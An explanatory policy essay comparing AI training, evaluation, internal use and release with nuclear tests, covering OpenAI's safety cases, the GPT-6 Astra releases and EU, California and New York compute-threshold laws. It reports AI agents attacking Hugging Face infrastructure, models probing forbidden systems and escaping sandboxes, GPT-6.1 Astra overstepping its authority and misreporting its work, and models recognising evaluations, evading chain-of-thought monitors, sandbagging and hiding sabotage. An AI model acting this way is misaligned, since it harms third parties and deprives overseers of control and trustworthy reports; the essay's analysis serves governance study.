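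OpenAI afterwards adopted rules that limit what its models can reach. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) commits the company to train its most advanced models without live internet access, and to require a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. These rules resemble the 1963 treaty more than the 1974 limit on yield. The 1963 treaty let tests continue underground if the debris stayed inside the country. OpenAI does not make this comparison. A training run, unlike an explosion, can also be interrupted. IT之家 reports that a new control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

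### Safety cases before training

On 28 September OpenAI argued that developers should have to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement-learning run before they continue it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* borrows the idea of a safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where it means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

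Safety cases were not new in AI, but they had mostly concerned later stages. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already included development, which it defined as designing, training and fine-tuning a system and adding safeguards. Under OpenAI's proposal, the developer makes the argument before a stage of training. Because the finished model does not yet exist, the argument has to be mostly about the safeguards around the run and how earlier checkpoints behaved.

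*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure for approving a training run. The training team writes a case for the run, covering alignment, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for gaps. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review both documents, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff do not respond in time to a high-priority alert, the run pauses automatically. After a serious incident, the company is supposed to publish its findings.

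OpenAI wrote these rules for itself, and the people who can veto a run work for OpenAI, which wants to finish it. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, so they would not have applied directly to the July evaluations.

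OpenAI later proposed that all leading developers should have to prove their safeguards are adequate before a model passes an agreed level of capability. The company would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki concedes that laboratories cannot easily compare perplexity scores and that the scores do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits. OpenAI complained that its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage without any assurance that other companies followed comparable standards.

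### Whether a large run is dangerous in itself

Before these incidents, some advocates of limits on computation had argued that a large enough training run could itself be an accident. For runs above a certain threshold of computation, they wanted government inspectors to evaluate the model at intervals and have the power to pause training. Above a higher threshold, training would require special permission. Models below the lower threshold could be evaluated after training, provided that their outputs had not yet reached people or vulnerable computer systems.

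The incidents support the general worry, since models did real harm while their developers were still working on them. A rule that begins at release would have come too late for Hugging Face. But the proviso about contact mattered more than the size of the run. None of these incidents occurred in pre-training, where a model only predicts text. An agent in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning may be issuing commands to computers, so its outputs already have contact with those computers, and the risk depends on what the computers connect to.

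Hacking evaluations add a hazard because developers run them without a released model's safeguards, in order to measure everything the model can do. OpenAI found afterwards that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. The weights, and therefore the training FLOP, were the same in both conditions.

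This is the main difference from fallout, which grew with yield because a larger fission explosion leaves more radioactive debris. The model behind most of the July attack was about the size of one that OpenAI already had. Anthropic's worst breach came from the oldest of the three models in its July report. The scale of the Hugging Face attack also depended heavily on how many agents were running at once, and a cap on training does not cover that computation.

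Some evidence does suggest that harm grows with computation. OpenAI found that probing of forbidden systems and unauthorised messages between agents both became more common as one of its training runs went on. But Anthropic's experiments suggest that the content of the training is more important. After Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that rewarded cheating, the model tried in simulations to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It had behaved much better before that training. Anthropic also found that adding training environments designed to improve alignment made biased reasoning less common, so extra computation can also make a model safer.

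Size still matters indirectly, because larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, and a weak model could not have carried out the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* accepts that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capability. A low enough cap on training size might therefore have prevented that attack. A cap would be less likely to have prevented Anthropic's breaches, because its models found an open connection and got in by exploiting weak passwords and using other basic techniques.

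## Release as the test: GPT-6 Astra and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

A company that has trained and evaluated a model still has to decide whether to release it. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which could break into well-protected systems on its own, and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor that did not reliably stay within its instructions.

OpenAI makes such decisions under its Preparedness Framework, a policy it first published in December 2023. The policy defines levels of dangerous capability, including High and, above it, Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. The policy requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model during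 development and before release, but it does not forbid OpenAI to release one.

### Four weeks from warning to release

Some officials saw Astra before the public knew it was dangerous. According to 机器之心's *刚刚，OpenAI全新模型Astra曝光* (2026), which relays a report by the technology site The Information, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, demonstrated the model to policymakers and regulators in Washington in late July, before its name was final. He showed several agents working together for long periods on hard problems. One person familiar with the plans expected Astra to be among the first models the federal government would review before release under the Trump administration's proposed framework.

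On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the evaluation results were only days old and that the company had reached its conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls, such as isolated testing environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the weights. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability, though OpenAI still intended to release Astra.

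By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the training data might have contained some of the answers, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while working on them it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it attacked a hardened browser and produced a file that let Astra run commands on the underlying computer as soon as the browser opened the file.

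In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to release Astra soon because it judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It had trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added software to detect hacking, and set up monitors that stop an agent when it seems to exceed its authority. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI relied on the other safeguards to catch the requests Astra did not refuse.

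The release began on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organisations in an OpenAI programme called Daybreak Access would get the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers would get it within days. OpenAI limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers, so ordinary customers got a model that refused many things it could do. OpenAI planned to extend that work to people who defend computer systems through another programme, Daybreak Blue.

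GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers 27 days after the "cannot rule out" statement. The Critical finding delayed the release and changed its terms, and OpenAI decided when the safeguards were good enough.

The evidence on that judgment was mixed. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test in which a model faces very hard hacking tasks and can try to break into the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 percent of runs and Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software it depends on. The attacks in both organisations' tests were simulated. The results are compatible because the tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave,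 but AISI's finding makes Astra's score of zero on OpenAI's own test less reassuring.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was meant to carry out complicated tasks with less supervision in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In internal tests it sometimes went beyond its task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Journal did not name.

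The problem was the model's behaviour, not a new level of capability. According to Mint, GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. A more persistent model is more useful, but it may also be more inclined to exceed a limit when the permitted methods fail. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off and told the Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work.

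The two decisions show that OpenAI has at least two standards for release. If a model has a dangerous capability, OpenAI requires safeguards, which it thought it could supply for GPT-6 Astra. Poor alignment can stop a release altogether, presumably because monitoring a model is a weak substitute for the model following its instructions. OpenAI describes alignment as its main defence and monitoring as an additional layer.

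OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) does not report whether OpenAI trained it from the shelved model. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model. The card reports that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work.

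That fault resembles one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Perhaps it was milder in the new model, or OpenAI applied a looser standard. Press accounts of the cancelled model gave no scores, so outsiders cannot compare the two. A threshold for a FLOP count or a yield would at least let them see whether each model exceeded it.

### What a company learns by releasing a model

The case for treating release as the test starts with models' ability to recognise an evaluation. Transformer, a publication on AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra was remarkably good at this, so it may have behaved well in order to pass. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations. If a model acts differently when it believes the work is real, developers can learn how it behaves in real use only by putting it to real use, much as Los Alamos exploded the Trinity device to find out whether it would work.

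Scale is another reason. OpenAI's simulation of internal Codex work, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes, used more than 54,000 tasks and found about half as many serious warnings about Astra's behaviour as about Sol's. That is a large trial, but it would probably miss a rare failure. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks. The chance of seeing this at least once in *n* tasks is

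1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ

If a model fails in a particular way once in a million tasks, a test of 54,000 tasks has about a 5 percent chance of revealing the failure. If a million customers then give the model ten tasks a day each, the failure would happen about ten times a day. These rates are invented to show the effect of scale, and nobody knows the real ones.

Release also produces data. OpenAI monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra in which the model works with software tools, partly to find ways to improve alignment. This monitoring takes considerable computation. It serves some of the same purpose as the instruments at Trinity, and a company can use the recorded data to train its next model.

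Rivals learn from a release too. Once a model is on sale, other developers can buy access and test it themselves instead of relying on the scores its maker chose to publish. Independent researchers can also compare it with its competitors. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about level with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Competitors may also be able to copy some of a model's skills by training their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2. By contrast, a foreign government that detected a nuclear explosion learned that the device worked and roughly how powerful it was, but little that would help it build the same device.

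So release does two of the jobs of a nuclear test. It proves a system in realistic conditions, and it informs the world, perhaps better than an explosion did.

### Fielding something that already works

The problem with treating release as the test is that the developer usually knows the most important facts by then. OpenAI knew that GPT-6 Astra could break into a hardened browser before any customer used it. Governments and rivals knew too, because OpenAI had announced its concern on 7 August and its conclusion on 1 September. Altman's demonstration in Washington came even earlier. Claude Mythos Preview also became famous for its hacking while only a select group of companies had access. In both cases the world learned about the model from what was published, and general release came later or not at all.

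Most customers could not have confirmed the hacking results, because OpenAI's published ExploitBench scores for Astra came from a version with Daybreak Blue access, and the ordinary version refuses much of that work. Unlike the B83's designers, who tested it at reduced yield, OpenAI measured Astra's full ability in private and then gave the public a restricted version.

Release also has a different purpose from a test. A state explodes a test device for information, whereas a company releases a model so that people will use it and pay for it. Bloomberg noted that GPT-6.2 Astra appeared days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was seeking new funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anything OpenAI learned from its customers was a useful by-product. The closer military parallel is a weapon's entry into service, such as the delivery of the B83 to the Air Force.

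Release also happens in stages. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations, then to paying customers, and gave separate groups access to its hacking functions. On 29 September, according to a note added to the model's system card (OpenAI, 2026), the company described "dots", agents that run continuously and use the same model. Such an agent may act in ways that no chat customer has seen, even though the model's weights have not changed. If release were the counterpart of a test, a treaty would have to specify whether each wider group of users and each new product was another test, and negotiators already had trouble defining a nuclear explosion.

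The most serious objection is that a model keeps its abilities whether or not the company releases it. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since deactivated it. By contrast, cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra did not by itself require OpenAI to delete the weights or stop using them. Similarly, South Africa's government could have used its untested bombs at any time, although it had never shown them to anyone.

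A defender of the analogy could answer that a test ban has the same limitation, but a test ban can do more to hinder later development. A state may not trust a new implosion design enough to build an arsenal around it without testing it first. A developer that doesn't release a model loses revenue and information from customers, but can still run the model, evaluate it and train a better one.

### Use inside the company

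Internal deployment is the hardest stage to classify, because the model does real work as it would after release, but outsiders see nothing. METR argued in 2025 that AI models can be dangerous before public deployment. The Hugging Face attack confirmed this the following year, although the models involved were being evaluated rather than doing ordinary work for employees.

OpenAI now treats internal use as a stage that needs its own evaluation. For Astra and similar models, it has introduced "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", so employees must wait for the result before using a model. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on internal deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* distinguishes the danger that criminals will misuse a model from the danger that the model will take harmful actions on its own, and points out that the second exists during internal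 development as well as after release.

Employees may work with a less protected model than customers do. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The agents in that evaluation ran without those safeguards. A rule requiring safeguards only at release would have covered customers' use of the model, which was already safer than the laboratory's own use.

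Models also do important work before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics by launch day. Mathematicians could wait a few weeks for such results without much harm. AI research by an unreleased model is more worrying, because the developer can use it to improve its next model without telling anyone.

OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-6.2 Astra show what this might involve. The company rated the model High for AI self-improvement, a category for skills that help build better AI. In one test, the model reads the code and records of failed OpenAI experiments and tries to work out what went wrong. In others, it tries to write faster programs for an OpenAI chip, cut the training time of a small language model, or improve a model through further training on a fixed budget. These skills are far more useful to an AI company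 than to most of its customers. OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model rated High in this category that it was deploying externally, so an unreleased model may have reached that level earlier.

The same system card describes how a model could do harm from inside the company. It could alter evaluation results, produce bad training data, put vulnerabilities into research software or mislead researchers about experiments. Each contribution might look like ordinary work and cause no immediate damage. If such work got past the checks, it could weaken the safety measures on later models, which would eventually affect customers who had never used the model responsible. OpenAI presents this as a possible threat and does not report that it has happened.

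The company relies on monitors to catch such behaviour by reading the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it acts, and these monitors are becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than Sol at controlling this text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When researchers told the model to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes hid sabotage. GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evasion than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. These results mostly show what a model can do when instructed, and OpenAI found that without such instructions Astra broke security rules less often than Sol. But they still weaken the assurance a company can give about work that outsiders can't inspect.

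Internal deployment resembles a test in that staff learn how a model behaves over long periods, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview. But it resembles fielding more, because the company is relying on the model to get work done. Nuclear weapons offer no good parallel, because an internally deployed model may help design its successor every day, which a warhead in storage does not do.

Rai reports Jain as saying that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which suggests that the bar for internal use may be lower. OpenAI could still consider the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra good enough to write code for its researchers. The model's tendency to exceed its authority and misreport its work would then be a problem for OpenAI's staff, who would be using it to build the models the company releases to customers.

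## The stage at which laws step in: the European Union, California and New York

OpenAI decided for itself that GPT-6 Astra was ready for customers and that GPT-6.1 Astra was not. The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law that sets when a developer has duties to people outside the company, such as giving notice, publishing a document or reporting an accident. All three laws determine which models they cover by the number of FLOP used in training. Most of the duties begin later, though, and the laws differ in how they treat models that never leave the company.

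### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for general-purpose models, which can competently do many kinds of task, when they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because regulators cannot easily judge that in advance, *Article 51* presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total (European Commission text, including amendments up to July 2026). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-4, a model from 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. The MIRI draft treaty would forbid any training run a tenth the size of that threshold, whereas the EU requires only notification.

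*Article 52* of the EU's AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission, starting when the model passes the threshold or when the developer learns that it will. Developers normally learn this early, because they plan large runs and reserve the chips in advance. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore tell them to estimate the total training compute before pre-training starts and to notify if the estimate is over 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The notice must give the figure and explain how the developer reached it. The Commission may therefore hear about a model before it exists, but Article 52 does not make the developer wait for permission to train it.

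Passing 10²⁵ FLOP is neither necessary nor sufficient for the strictest rules to apply. A developer whose model passes this threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but not that its safeguards make it harmless, because the Commission considers that the risks of a well-protected model still need managing. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

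#### When a model's life begins

Under the guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes everything the same developer later does to the model, before or after it goes on sale. Developers have to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout that cycle, which on the Commission's reading includes the months of training.

It also settles a question the MIRI draft leaves open. Ten post-training runs on one model add up to a single total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by dividing the work. The total includes computation used to generate private training data, even data the developer throws away. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, all 100 count. The attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning would presumably count for the same reason, though the guidelines do not mention them by name.

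The total leaves out evaluations, failed experiments and exploratory research that only adds to the staff's knowledge. It also leaves out the training of a "parent" model whose answers a developer uses to train a smaller one.

#### What waits for the market

The Act's other duties mostly depend on "placing on the market", which means making a model available in the Union for the first time, for instance through a website, a download or a cloud service. For each such model, the developer must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also evaluate it, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. *Recital 114*, part of the Act's preamble, calls for evaluating the model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market".

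These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, request measures to reduce risk such as a recall, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027. The guidelines list no power to forbid a training run.

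### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first American law on the safety of the most advanced models. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), available in full in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to exceed that number. A company can therefore come under the law on the first day of a training run. Most of the law's duties apply to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million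 in the previous year.

A large developer must write its own framework for dealing with catastrophic risk, publish it and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident has to involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. The framework must cover the decision to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, the security of unreleased weights, and the danger that a model in internal use will get around its overseers.

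The public duties begin at release. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on or before the day it deploys a new frontier model. The report covers basic facts such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played. Giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so AISI's early access to Claude Mythos Preview would not have required a report.

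A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public cannot obtain these summaries under the state's public-records law.

The law also requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, and no public account suggests damage near a billion dollars. It would therefore qualify only if OpenAI's agents had used deceptive techniques against the company to subvert its controls, in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. The agents did get around their restrictions, but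 they were in a hacking evaluation. This reading of the law is an inference, and lawyers could argue over each condition. Incident reports are also confidential, so outsiders may never learn how OpenAI read the definition.

Each violation can cost up to $1 million. A developer may still train a model of any size without announcing the run and use the model internally indefinitely.

### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act ended up similar to California's law, although the 2025 bill went further on release. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, the bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the whole article and has no such prohibition. The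 codified version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Much of the new text comes from California's law, often word for word. It has the same 10²⁶ threshold and revenue test, and it also requires a published framework, a transparency report at deployment and regular confidential summaries on internal use. Developers have to report a critical safety incident sooner than in California, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. The reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

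New York also has a rule that California lacks. No large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and a payment towards the new office's costs. Because the rule covers "develop", on its face it prohibits training a model without meeting these conditions, well before evaluation or release. But the statement has to give only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. It need not describe the model or the planned run, and the section does not let the office reject a complete statement because the model is dangerous. The office may ask for more information, but the rule works as a register of companies and would not stop a training run by a company that had complied.

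The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. A full year would come to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the rule's revenue threshold, though the office can add the unpaid share and its costs.

### The American order of 2023

The federal government once asked for earlier notice than either state does now. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article first published in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, describes President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 as the first working example of a training compute threshold.

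Belfield, a Cambridge researcher writing while the executive order was in force, lists what the American government required of companies. They had to give notice of planned frontier training runs, describe how they protected the training process and the weights from attack, report large data centres and share safety test results. The threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP, which California and New York later adopted. Companies did not need approval for a run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and neither state law requires companies to give notice of a planned run.

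### One unreleased model under each law

Suppose that a company with several billion dollars in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2027, evaluates it, has its staff use it for six months and never releases it. The company trains the model in California, and some of the staff who use it work in New York. With the 50,000 chips assumed earlier, which together perform 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, the run would take

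3 × 10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁹ per second) = 1.5 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 174 days

It would pass the European threshold on the sixth day and the American one on the 58th.

| Event | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training starts | Notify the Commission within two weeks, if the company means to sell the model in the EU | Have a published framework | Have a published framework and a disclosure statement on file |
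| Evaluation | Assess and reduce systemic risk, if the Act applies | Follow the framework | Follow the framework |
| Six months of internal use | Disputed | About two confidential summaries | About two confidential summaries |
| Critical or serious incident | Report it, if the Act applies | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| No release | No public summary of training data, unless internal use counts as placing on the market | No transparency report | No transparency report |

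The state laws are fairly clear on this. The public would see a general framework, probably one the company had already published for earlier models, and perhaps nothing about this model. Officials would receive summaries of any assessments the company had made of its internal use of the model. New York's law would not apply if the company trained and used the model entirely outside the state.

In the EU, the answer depends first on whether the company planned to sell the model there. If it did and then changed its mind, as OpenAI did with the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, it would have had to notify the Commission around the start of the run. If it never planned to sell the model, it may not be a "provider", which the Act defines as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes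 into service. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, counts pre-training and post-training among the exempt activities. That reading is consistent with the Commission's request for notice during training only if the request concerns models bound for the market, and the guidelines describe the companies expected to give notice in those terms.

It is less clear how the rules apply to internal use. Apollo reads the exemption as covering only the time before any deployment, including internal deployment. However, Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* also points out that the relevant article mentions "placing on the market" general-purpose models but not putting them into service, so a company could claim that internal use alone triggers no obligations. The Commission's guidelines count internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to a product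 or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the Union. A model that writes part of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe might count, depending on what "essential" means.

The European Commission's earlier *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) goes further. It describes an exception for purely internal uses of a model that a company has built into its own system, but says the exception does not cover models with systemic risk. On that reading, six months of internal use could bring this model under the Act even if no customer ever used it or anything made with it. The 2025 guidelines do not repeat this point in their list of examples. They are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

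The company might also use the unreleased model to train a smaller one for sale. The parent's 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP need not count towards the smaller model's total, so the product could stay below 10²⁵ even though much of its skill came from the larger run. The Commission could respond by designating the smaller model. It could also argue that the two models belong to one life cycle, because the guidelines mention this kind of training as a reason for defining a model broadly. The California and New York laws do not specify how to count a parent model's compute, and they do not let officials designate a model below the threshold.

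Under Biden's order, the government would have learned more about this model than it does under the state laws. Officials would have known about the training run before it started and received the results of the company's safety tests.

### Size as a way to select models

These laws use the size of a training run to decide which models and companies deserve attention, but none of them limits that size. The journal article recommends this use, calling a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". The reason is the same one the MIRI drafters gave for their ceiling, which is that developers can count FLOP in advance but cannot reliably predict capabilities.

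The AI laws are closer to the 1976 treaty's rule on observers at large peaceful explosions than to the 1974 ceiling on weapon tests, although they mostly require documents rather than on-site observers. This comparison does not appear in the laws or the commentary on them.

A threshold used as a filter can misclassify a model without doing much damage if someone can correct the mistake. The EU lets developers contest the presumption and lets the Commission apply the rules to models below the threshold. The state laws define the models they cover by training compute, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is outside them however dangerous it is. As algorithms improve, models as capable as those the state laws cover today could also fall below the states' threshold. The Commission can change its threshold, but only the legislatures can change the one in California and New York, though officials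 in both states have to report regularly on whether their laws need updating.

The state laws contain one indirect limit on training. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. If a company promised in its framework to stop training when a model reached a certain level of capability, continuing would be a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million in California. But the company chooses that limit and can remove it by rewriting the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

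Belfield proposed going further in stages. Companies would first notify the government of a training run, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval beforehand, as they do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. A regulator could refuse approval if not satisfied. The EU now requires the first stage, notification at the start of training, for models bound for its market. No jurisdiction discussed here has moved to the next stage.

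## What a training cap limits under each answer

No law in force limits the size of a training run, so nobody has seen what a training cap does. Advocates of a cap look to nuclear test bans instead, and what they can learn from them depends on which stage of AI development corresponds to the nuclear explosion.

### The functions of a test, stage by stage

The table rates how fully each stage in an AI model's life does what a nuclear test did. The ratings are a judgement based on the cases above, and no source has proposed them.

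| Function of a nuclear test | Training run | Evaluation | Internal deployment | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design knowledge | Partial: a run shows whether a method works, but mostly through the scores of its checkpoints | Strong: trials of Mythos Preview revealed hacking skills that Anthropic had not set out to train | Partial: Anthropic's staff saw the model's most worrying behaviour while using it | Partial: OpenAI learns from customers' use of GPT-6 Astra, after it has settled the design |
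| Proof that it works | Weak: finishing a run does not show what the model can do | Strong: AISI had Mythos Preview take over a simulated network | Partial: the model does real work, but only the company sees it | Strong: customers try the model on their own tasks, though OpenAI already knew Astra's main abilities |
| Demonstration to others | Weak: OpenAI never meant to show anyone the research model behind the Hugging Face attack | Strong, if published: rivals learned about Mythos Preview from AISI and Anthropic | Weak: California and New York receive only confidential summaries | Strong: competitors can buy access |
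| Outside effects | Partial: a model in training reached the internet in September 2026 | Strong: about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face | Unclear: OpenAI describes sabotage of its research as a threat and reports no case | Strong: ChatGPT had 100 million users within months |
| Detectability | Partial: outsiders can see a large data centre but not what its chips are doing | Weak: a median attempt on AISI's hardest network cost GPT-6.2 Astra $168 | Weak: outsiders usually learn of it only if the company tells them | Strong: the company announces it |

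Evaluation and release each do most of what a nuclear test did, while the training run does none of it fully. Some of these ratings are debatable. In reinforcement learning, the scores are part of the training, and counting them that way would raise the training run's rating for design knowledge to "strong". The harm at Hugging Face came from poor containment, and an evaluation on properly isolated machines would have no more outside effect than a well-sealed underground explosion. Release is easy to detect only when it is public, and a company could secretly give a model to its country's armed forces.

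The table has no row for making the weapon, because nuclear tests did not produce weapons. An AI model, however, is made almost entirely in the training run, so nearly all of a training cap's effect would come from preventing larger models from being made. The cap would also prevent some learning and some accidents.

### Two states after a year

Suppose two states, A and B, each have 100,000 H100-class chips and one existing model, which took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Each wants to train a successor with ten times as much compute, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model sizes are invented but fall in the range that current laws were written for, since the existing models are above the European threshold and below the American one.

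Assume that each chip achieves 40 percent of its top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Together the chips then perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

and the two runs that matter take

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 25,000 seconds ≈ 7 hours

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 145 days

The smaller run is the largest that the MIRI draft treaty would allow. The drafters' more favourable assumptions gave 2.8 hours.

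The two states now follow one of three rules, depending on which stage counts as the test. If it is the training run, the counterpart of a test ban is a cap on training compute, here 10²⁴ FLOP. If it is the release, the counterpart is a ban on release. If it is evaluation, the literal counterpart would be a ban on evaluating models, but actual proposals use evaluations to stop training, so the example does too. Both states obey the rule, buy no new chips, and otherwise train as much as they can.

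After a year under the cap, neither state has a model larger than the old one, but their chips have been free for other work. A year of computing on 100,000 chips is about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 25 times what the old model took to train. The states can use it to run that model, or to carry out about 1,260 separate training runs at the ceiling. Those runs would be enough to train the forbidden successor in pieces, unless the treaty counts repeated runs on one model together.

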